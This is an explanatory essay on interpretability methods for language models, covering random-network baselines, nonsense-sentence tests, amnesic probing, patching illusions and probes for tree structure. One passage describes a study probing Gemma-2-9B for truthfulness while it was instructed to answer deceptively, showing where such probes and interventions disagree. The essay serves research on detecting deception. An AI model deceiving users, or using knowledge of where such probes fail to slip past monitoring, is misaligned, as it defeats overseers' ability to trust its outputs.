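In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. It made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a thousand comparisons on pure noise will produce about fifty false positives.

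*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem and a harder one. They ran BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Like the salmon researchers, they found correlations, which a correction for multiple comparisons would remove.

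A probe trained on the same random network also did better than guessing. Even a random network gives different words different numbers, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be unfavourable. It can therefore do better than guessing without using anything BERT learned. Other methods have similar failures. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features without using labels, found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.

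Their remedy is to replace guessing with a more demanding comparison. A researcher makes many copies of the network with random weights, trains a probe on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained model) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high to rule out chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. If none match, p is about 0.01.

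Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap did widen towards the later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the random ones.

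BERT may still represent sentiment despite the film-review result, because the experiment used 1,000 sentences and one small model, and a test of that size can miss a real difference. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained model adds.

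The answer also depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. So a good part of the "map" was already in the word vectors. It came from training, and in that sense it belongs to the model, but the layers do not compute it from context. Randomising the word vectors as well would have tested what training as a whole contributes, rather than only what the trained layers add.

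Hewitt and Manning's probe for grammar trees does well by this standard, because it recovered far more links from BERT-large than from an untrained network. The control also takes fairly little compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and other comparisons, such as shuffled labels, need no new networks. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

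They also call a comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. A probe for dangerous requests could do better on the trained model than on any random network by detecting violent words, if training had made those words easier to read from the activations. To rule out that explanation, the researcher has to change the text.

### Grammar without meaning

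The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. A probe that reads only grammar should handle it as well as any other sentence. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell tested this idea by replacing many of the words in already parsed sentences with invented words of the same grammatical type and with the same endings. "The owls frightened the clerk" might become "The blicks strobed the norg". The parse stays the same, but familiar meanings can no longer help the probe.

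All the probes trained on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa did worse than they had on ordinary sentences. With the probe that scores recovered links, BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that had only individual word vectors and word positions.

The results for Hewitt and Manning's structural probe were less favourable. Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from simply linking each word to its neighbour.

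Baselines with no information about grammar do so well partly because the task is easier than it sounds. These probes predict only which words are linked, not which word depends on which or by what relation. A five-word sentence has just 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are far more common than others. Including directions and relations would raise the number to more than a billion.

Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack grammar. They trained their probes on ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful clue to grammar, so the probes may have come to rely on meaning even if the activations also held a purely grammatical signal. The invented words were also unfamiliar to the language models, whose activations may have represented the nonsense sentences less well than ordinary ones. They recommend training probes on nonsense sentences too, but had too few invented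 words to do this themselves.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a way round this shortage. The method replaces a third or two thirds of the words in a treebank with real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical role. This produces enough nonsense sentences for both training and testing, using only words in the language model's vocabulary.

Behavioural tests can check for structure without a probe. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a 2018 study by Gulordava and others, who found that language models could predict whether a verb should be singular or plural even in nonsensical sentences. They took this as evidence that the models track abstract structure.

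The newer work's own experiment tested structural priming, the tendency to repeat a construction after meeting it. People show this tendency even when the earlier sentence is nonsense. In language models, nonsense sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" had a lopsided effect. One construction tended to make whatever followed more likely, whether or not the two sentences shared a structure. Models may therefore be less sensitive to abstract structure than the verb test suggests, at least for this kind of repetition.

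### Trees from counting words

Researchers use nonsense words to test whether a probe relies on clues in the input sentences. How the training text shapes the structure inside a model is a separate question. Nava and Wyart argue that trees of concepts can arise because words for closely related things tend to appear near each other in that text.

They counted which nouns appear within 16 words of one another in English Wikipedia and gave each pair a score:

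M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what it would be if they occurred independently. The score is 0 for pairs that meet as often as chance predicts and 1 for pairs that meet three times as often. It can never exceed 2. On average, the score falls as the distance d between two words in WordNet grows, roughly following the curve

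f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

The words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" show how this produces a tree structure. Flowers and trees are plants, birds and fish are animals, and plants and animals are organisms. "Flower" is 2 links from "tree", through "plant", and 4 links from "bird" or "fish". The curve's value is 1.967 at 0 links, 0.166 at 2 links and 0.014 at 4 links.

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
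|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Now give the plants the value 1 and the animals −1, and multiply each row of the table by these values. The row for "flower" gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, which is about 2.11. The row for "tree" gives the same, and the rows for "bird" and "fish" give −2.11. The result is the original pattern, 2.11 times as large. A pattern that keeps its shape in this way is called an eigenvector of the table, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. This table has four:

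| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 |

Word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word from nearby words, in effect uses these patterns as coordinates. It keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, up to the number of dimensions available, and gives the larger ones more weight. One coordinate therefore separates plants from animals, and others with less weight separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The vectors reproduce the tree from the top down, although word2vec isn't trained on WordNet.

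The order of the splits doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the curve. In the four-word table, the broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones whenever "flower" scores higher with "tree" than with "bird". Nava and Wyart prove this more generally for category trees in which every category has the same number of subcategories and all branches are equally deep. In these trees, the main splits appear in order from broad to narrow if the score is positive and falls with distance.

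Real word counts are noisier, so the prediction was tested on 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting category. The test compared the leading patterns predicted by the curve with those in word2vec-style vectors and in the vectors that Gemma-2B stores for its tokens. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction far better than they did after the words were shuffled.

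The match with word2vec is less surprising than the match with Gemma, because Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence scores. It mainly shows that the average curve describes individual trees reasonably well. Gemma's vectors came from training a transformer to predict text, which the theory does not cover, so the match with Gemma is a real test. That test is limited because the analysis left out words with more than one common meaning, and the main test used stored vectors rather than the activations Gemma computes as it reads a sentence.

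Park and colleagues derived the perpendicular geometry of concepts from the effect that a concept's vector should have on the next word. Nava and Wyart applied the same geometric test to vectors built only from their fitted curve and found nearly the same right angles. Finding this geometry in a language model doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, because word counts would produce the geometry without one.

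Training put the pattern into Gemma's vectors, so it is a real part of the model even though it comes from regularities in text. Almost everything else a language model learns also comes from such regularities. The theory does not settle whether Gemma uses the pattern. Nava and Wyart allow that it may be useful to the model, even though it did not arise because it was useful.

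## The objection that a model may not use what a probe finds

Training can leave a pattern in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's output. The tree of categories that Nava and Wyart traced to word counts may be such a pattern. The same doubt applies to every probe result, because an activation can contain information that no later step uses.

A made-up activation with two numbers is enough to show this. Suppose the rest of the model computes its output as three times the first number, and the second number is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for all others. A probe could predict tense without error, yet setting the second number to 0 in every sentence would leave every output the same. In general, a direction u is unused if

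f(h + c·u) = f(h) for every activation h and every number c

where f stands for everything the model computes from that activation onwards. A probe's score depends only on the activations and the labels. Since f plays no part in it, even a perfect score leaves open whether the model uses the direction. That matters less for an alarm than for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

### Carrying information and representing something

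Philosophers draw a related distinction between information and representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as whatever a person can learn from an object's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation can be false. Smoke, for example, carries information about the fire that produced it. A rock and a thermometer both carry information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature, and it may do so only for the person who reads it.

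A researcher with a probe might find grammatical information in an activation even if the model doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as a part of a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The paper distinguishes the vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as "the subject is plural". A probe shows that a vehicle and a content are correlated, but not that the vehicle's function is to encode that content and so drive behaviour.

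Neuroscience has the same difficulty. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, notes that a scientist may be able to decode information from a brain area even if that information never reaches the rest of the system. In that case the information has no role in producing behaviour, and calling it a representation may be a mistake.

### Harding's criteria on one sentence

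Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. A set of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

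Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. In one of the paper's examples, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". If BERT correctly ranks "waves" above "wave", the reason may be that it represents the subject as singular, even though the plural "children" is next to the gap.

Checking for information is ordinary probing, here for whether the subject is singular or plural.

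To check whether the model uses the subject's number (singular or plural), the researcher removes that information from the activation and leaves everything else as it was. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.99 before the change, its uncertainty was 0.08 bits. If it gives 0.5 afterwards, its uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the model's later layers extract the number. Probes for other properties, such as the sentence's parse, should give almost the same predictions as before. If the model uses the number, it should now give "waves" and "wave" about equal probability.

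An intervention on what the probe finds has to make the model's output worse in the expected way. Harding borrows an example from a referee, in which a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention shifted these to 50 per cent each, that would be evidence that the model had lost track of whether the subject was singular or plural. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, it would still be choosing a singular verb, so the intervention would have damaged something other than the subject's number.

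A researcher can look for misrepresentation in the model's errors. Suppose BERT wrongly preferred "wave" and a probe read its activation as plural. The researcher would push the activation towards "singular", again leaving everything else alone. If this made "waves" more likely, the model had been misrepresenting the number of the subject.

Philosophers disagree about whether the last criterion, misrepresentation, is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. It also objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria similar to information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction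 Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that compares pairs of inputs. If part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, calling this a misrepresentation may help explain the wrong answer.

No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, so the evidence is stronger when an intervention removes more of a property and disturbs less of everything else.

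### Properties that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for unused information in models by training them on a task where that information could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the answers. They trained similar models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense.

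The models were older designs. One added up the vectors of a sentence's words. The others were LSTMs, which process words in order, and they used three different ways of combining the results. Some models started with word vectors pretrained on other text, and others started with random vectors. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Pretrained vectors, mixed tenses | Pretrained vectors, past only | Random vectors, mixed tenses | Random vectors, past only |
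|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| LSTM, average | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% | 63.9% | 62.9% |

Making tense useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could predict tense. Starting from random vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered the probe's accuracy much more, so most of the information about tense came from the pretrained vectors. The rest may not all come from training, since probes can do better than chance even on untrained networks. Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern when probes predicted whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

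The automatic rules for sorting by tense agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89 per cent of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem by using made-up strings of letters. One string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance. The probes did worse on models with shorter activations, although these models were about as good at the task. A model with longer activations than its task requires may therefore be more likely to keep irrelevant information.

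These results show that a model doesn't always use information that a probe can decode, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models. Tense is irrelevant to a classifier trained only on past-tense text, but it is often useful to a model that predicts the next word of any text.

### Deleting every direction that predicts a property

A more direct test is to delete the information from a trained model and see whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, using a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

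1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions it relies on from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

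If w is a direction of length 1, deleting it changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (w · h)w

In the toy film reviews, the probe relied on the direction (1, −1), which becomes (1, −1)/√2 when scaled to length 1. A favourable review at (3, 1) has a component of √2 along this direction, so deleting that component moves the review to (2, 2). An unfavourable review at (1, 3) also moves to (2, 2), so the probe can no longer distinguish the two. Real activations have many more dimensions, and other directions may still predict the property after the first deletion, so the procedure repeats.

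Deleting enough of an activation will damage a model whatever the deleted directions mean. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. They made the deletions in BERT's last layer, both with the word to be predicted visible in the input and with it hidden, as it was during much of BERT's training. Before any deletion, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time when the word was visible and 57 to 58 per cent of the time when it was hidden. The probe scores below are for visible words.

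| Property | Majority guess | Probe accuracy | Word visible, property deleted | Word visible, random deleted | Word hidden, property deleted | Word hidden, random deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
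| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe could decode but the model seemed not to need. The probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but deleting what it relied on left the model's accuracy at predicting visible words almost unchanged, at 94.2 per cent compared with 94.0 before. Predicting a visible word is easy, though, since the answer is in the input. When the word was hidden, the deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

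The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, such as "subject" or "object", is weak. Elazar and colleagues conclude that it does, because accuracy at predicting visible words fell from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent when they removed this information. But their procedure deleted 738 directions from an activation of 768 numbers, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. When the words were hidden, the procedure deleted the entire activation, so random deletion gave an identical result.

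The best evidence that BERT uses grammar comes from deleting its information about 12 broad parts of speech. This did far more damage than deleting random directions, whether the word was visible or hidden. The errors were also of the expected kind. When the word was hidden, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, compared with 84 per cent after random deletions. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. Among the errors that Elazar and colleagues inspected by hand, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

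A deletion can also remove information that only correlates with the property. A word's position in the sentence, for example, is related to its grammatical role. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the layer that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74 per cent when the model could see the word it was predicting and 20 per cent when that word was hidden, so the deletion had removed much more than those relations.

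Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deleting a property when the word was visible. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score does not guarantee a large effect.

### Why a deletion may have no effect

If deleting information doesn't change a model's answers, it seems that the model didn't use that information. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using a task where they knew which information the answer depended on.

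Rozanova and colleagues used examples that replaced one noun phrase in a sentence with another. "She bought a bird" follows from "She bought an owl", because owls are birds. Negation reverses the inference, so "She did not buy an owl" follows from "She did not buy a bird". The right answer depends on only two features, the relation between the nouns and the kind of context they are in. The researchers deleted each feature separately, then both together, and finally the correct answer itself. The table shows the change in accuracy for two versions of the language model RoBERTa, both of which started at about 80 per cent.

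| Deleted information | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Kind of context | −0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Both features | +0.3 points | −1.7 points |
| The correct answer | −1.6 points | −16.5 points |

The reasoning behind amnesic probing would imply that the first version used neither of the features that determine the answer, and hardly used the answer itself. Rozanova and colleagues allow that a model might have learned some unrelated shortcut, but a shortcut would not explain the last row. If the final classifier still gives the right answer, the information must still be there in some form, even though newly trained probes can no longer detect it. The deletion therefore did not meet Harding's requirement that it remove the information for every plausible probe, including the model's own classifier.

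Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the activations hold the same information many times over, and that the procedure deletes too few directions when a property has only two or three labels. Their random controls support this, since deleting a small number of random directions never did any damage. BERT's phrase boundaries also had only two labels, and the procedure deleted just 36 directions for starts and 22 for ends when the word was visible. The lack of any effect is therefore weaker evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries than it first appears.

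They also tried the reverse test, deleting everything except the directions the probes had found. As they restored these directions step by step, accuracy rose quickly for the relation between the nouns and for the correct answer. For the kind of context, it rose barely faster than with random directions. The random results varied widely, and as few as three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy, so a single random comparison could overstate or understate the importance of the probes' directions.

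A model may also use information before the layer where a researcher deletes it. Elazar and colleagues repeated their deletions at every layer of BERT. When words in the input were hidden, deleting information about phrase boundaries did the most damage around layers 5 to 7 of 12. They suggest that the model has finished using this information by the last layer.

Later layers can also restore information that a researcher deletes. After Elazar and colleagues deleted information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers above still came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite another kind of repair, in which normally inactive parts of a language model take over when a researcher disables the part before them. In such cases,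 removing the information barely changes the model's output, even though the model had been using it.

### Where probes and interventions disagree

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares the two kinds of evidence in a model that counts objects in pictures. The model divides each picture into squares and computes an activation for every square. It reads its answer from one extra activation, the classification token. The pictures contained between one and ten black shapes, and the model counted them perfectly.

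Huang and Chang used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from one picture into another. In a typical case, one picture showed objects A and B, and the other showed only A. If A's activation describes only A, copying it from the first picture to the second should make no difference. But in the middle layers, copying it changed the model's answer from one to two, even though linear probes recovered the total count poorly from such activations. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

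| Activation | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Square containing an object | Weakly decodable, changes the answer | Over 90% decodable, no effect |
| Classification token | Over 90% decodable, no effect | Over 90% decodable, changes the answer |

The lack of effect in the last layers is partly due to the model's design. After the last attention step, nothing can pass from an object's square to the classification token, so the count stored in the square cannot reach the answer. Conversely, the middle layers show that a model can use information that a probe barely detects. That information seems to have been real but incomplete. When the full picture had three objects, copying one object's activation into a picture with a single object raised the answer to two but never to three.

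The classification token may have had no effect in the middle layers because later attention steps were still adding to it and could override the copied value, though Huang and Chang present this explanation as preliminary. They studied one model on simple artificial pictures and used 20 pairs of pictures for the copying experiments.

The features most closely aligned with a probe can also differ from those that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 candidate features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small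 change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

They then deleted sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and deleting 54 changed up to 27 per cent. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random sets changed 1 per cent. The 27 per cent is close to the best case. Over five repetitions with 23 shared features, the averages were 10.5 per cent for the shared features, 5.9 for the probe-only features and 1.0 for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent, in the same order.

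Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their expected influence on the answer, which gave those features an advantage. That advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because in further comparisons, each averaged over five repetitions, the features with the greatest expected influence did poorly on their own.

| What they deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
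| 16 features, chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the greatest expected influence | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

In the first row, the probe's direction did affect the model's answers, so the probe found at least some information that the model uses. But the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights don't necessarily drive the behaviour, because a feature can point in the probe's direction and hardly ever be active. Tiwari and colleagues found that the probe's information identified influential features well once they also accounted for how active each feature was. They studied mainly one model at one layer.

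### Interventions that create their own effect

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues show that changing an activation along a direction may alter a model's output exactly as expected, even when the model does not normally use that direction.

For example, suppose a small model takes an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and has the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number contributes to the output, because the model doesn't use the first and the second is always 0.

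Now take input A with x = 1 and input B with x = −1, and copy different parts of A's activation into B's.

| Copied from A to B | B's activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

In the last row, copying the component along (1, 1, 0) appears to work because it gives B the output that belongs to A, but copying either of the two numbers in this direction separately has no effect. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. Copying along the diagonal uses that difference to change the second number, which could affect the output but never varies in normal operation.

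A linear probe along (1, 1, 0) would also separate the two inputs perfectly. Even ablation would seem to confirm that the model uses this direction, because removing it makes the output 0 for both inputs. Probing, patching and ablation would all support the same false conclusion about how the model normally works.

Steering has the same weakness. Adding (0, 1, 0) to any activation raises the output by 2, so a researcher can control the output by changing the second number, even though that number never varies in normal operation. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control behaviour, but showing that the model relies on it takes further evidence of how activations vary along that direction in normal operation, and what that variation affects.

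Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real language models. In one task, a model completed sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". They found a direction in a perceptron layer that seemed to carry information about the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributed very little to the task. They argue that such directions should be common in perceptron layers, because the last step of each layer discards many directions in its internal activation.

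The risk is greater when researchers search for a direction by optimising its effect on the output, because the search may create the pathway it seems to discover. A more flexible search, such as one that can bend activation space as well as choose directions in it, has more ways to produce the effect, so its success is even weaker evidence that the pathway was already there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject this account of the method. They argue that its definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues observed resulted from how the interventions were trained and evaluated. They still say the examples advanced the field. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching. In the task about names, they also found a direction that passed further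 tests of its role in the computation. This direction was in the running sum that the layers add to, where they think false successes are less likely than inside a perceptron layer.

### A case with several checks

An intervention is more convincing if the researcher did not choose the direction for its effect, and if the intervention impairs only the tasks that should need that direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that meets both conditions in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They asked whether models trained on both images and text use what they learned from images to answer text-only questions.

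In Chameleon-7B, researchers took the difference between the average vector for text tokens and the average for image tokens. Deleting this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on questions about following a route by 27.6 percentage points but raised it on questions about logical expressions by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had as selective an effect when deleted across the first eight layers. Deleting the same direction made almost no difference in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of matching design. Putting the deleted information back at the next layer restored 8 points of the lost accuracy.

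Zhang and colleagues found layer 5 by searching for the largest effect, so 27.6 points is the peak and not a typical value. They did not choose the direction by searching for the largest effect, which makes a false success like the one in the three-number model less likely. The results are good evidence that Chameleon needs this direction to answer route questions, but they do not show which later steps depend on it or what those steps compute.

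The same study includes a contrasting case in BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images through separate pathways. A probe restricted to the corresponding direction in the interpreting pathway reached 73 per cent accuracy, but deleting that direction did not selectively reduce performance on spatial tasks. Deleting larger groups of directions reduced performance on the logic tasks at least as much as on the spatial ones. In the generating pathway, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the logic tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interpreting pathway holds spatial information, but so mixed with other information that they could not delete it on its own.

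## Two tests of whether language models use hierarchical structure

The direction that Zhang and colleagues deleted from Chameleon separates image tokens from text tokens. It has no levels or branches, so deleting it doesn't show whether models use hierarchical structure. Two other studies from 2026 tested this with both probes and interventions. Dawes and colleagues, using a method they call H-probes, put a small tree in the prompt and asked models for a path through it. Sakata and colleagues studied trees that models learned in training, such as the one that places Tokyo in Japan and Japan in Asia.

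### Paths through a tree of seven nodes

Each prompt in the H-probes study contained a tree drawn in plain text characters. The trees were binary, meaning every node above the bottom row had two children. They had three or seven nodes, labelled with random numbers. The model had to name the shortest path from one node to another, or a path that visited three nodes in turn. In one such tree, the root is 5 and its children are 0 and 3. The children of 0 are 6 and 2, and the children of 3 are 4 and 1. The shortest path from 6 to 4 is 6, 0, 5, 3, 4.

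Dawes and colleagues tested three DeepSeek models that reason at length before answering and three older Qwen chat models. They saved the activations at the node labels in each model's final answer and compressed them with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They kept the first ten directions, which reduced each activation to a list of ten numbers. In most layers, those ten directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation.

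The distance probe converted the ten numbers into five so that the distance between two nodes matched their path length in the tree as closely as possible. The depth probe predicted a node's depth with a single weighted sum. The table gives the results at each model's best layer. Typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and a correlation of 1 would mean predicted depth rose exactly in line with true depth.

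| Model | Correct paths | Typical error in distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.1 links | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 70.5% | 0.8 links | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 88.5% | 0.6 links | 0.37 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.1 links | 0.21 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.1% | 1.2 links | 0.30 |
| Qwen 14B | 17.9% | 1.1 links | 0.34 |

The distance probe did best on the two models that were good at the task. This may be because those models build a map of the tree and follow it, but word order could produce the same pattern. In the path 6, 0, 5, 3, 4, as in every shortest path, the number of links between any two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer. A probe that detected only a node's place in the answer would therefore do well on a model that writes correct paths and badly on one that doesn't. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it breaks the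 labels' connection with both word order and the tree.

Paths that double back can distinguish the two explanations. To go from 6 to 2 and then to 5, a model should write 6, 0, 2, 0, 5. The two mentions of 0 are two places apart in the answer but refer to the same node in the tree. Dawes and colleagues show several paths of this kind as evidence that the activations follow the tree, but they picked most of these examples for their quality. A score for all such repeated nodes would be better evidence.

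They also tried the probes on larger trees, with three or four levels below the root and up to half of the nodes missing. The distance probe transferred well. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depths at only about 0.2 to 0.3, though they had not been much better on the small trees.

### Deleting six directions

To test whether the models used this structure, Dawes and colleagues deleted the probes' directions at one layer and had the model answer again. The deletion replaced each activation x with

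x → (I − P)x

Here Px is the part of x in the subspace the probes read, and Ix is x itself. The subspace had six dimensions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe. This intervention is much smaller than the amnesic probing of BERT.

Dawes and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before the deletion. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the score, so they needed other deletions for comparison. They deleted random directions, and also the leading principal components, to see the effect of removing whatever varies most. On the small trees, deleting the probes' directions consistently lowered accuracy, and lowered it more than deleting random directions did. There is little evidence for the weaker models. The smallest Qwen model had only 13 correct answers to test, compared with 353 for the 7B DeepSeek model.

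When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 principal components instead of ten in the largest DeepSeek model, the probe's predictions matched the trees much better. But deleting the directions found with 50 components unexpectedly changed the model's scores for the correct answer's tokens much less than deleting those found with ten.

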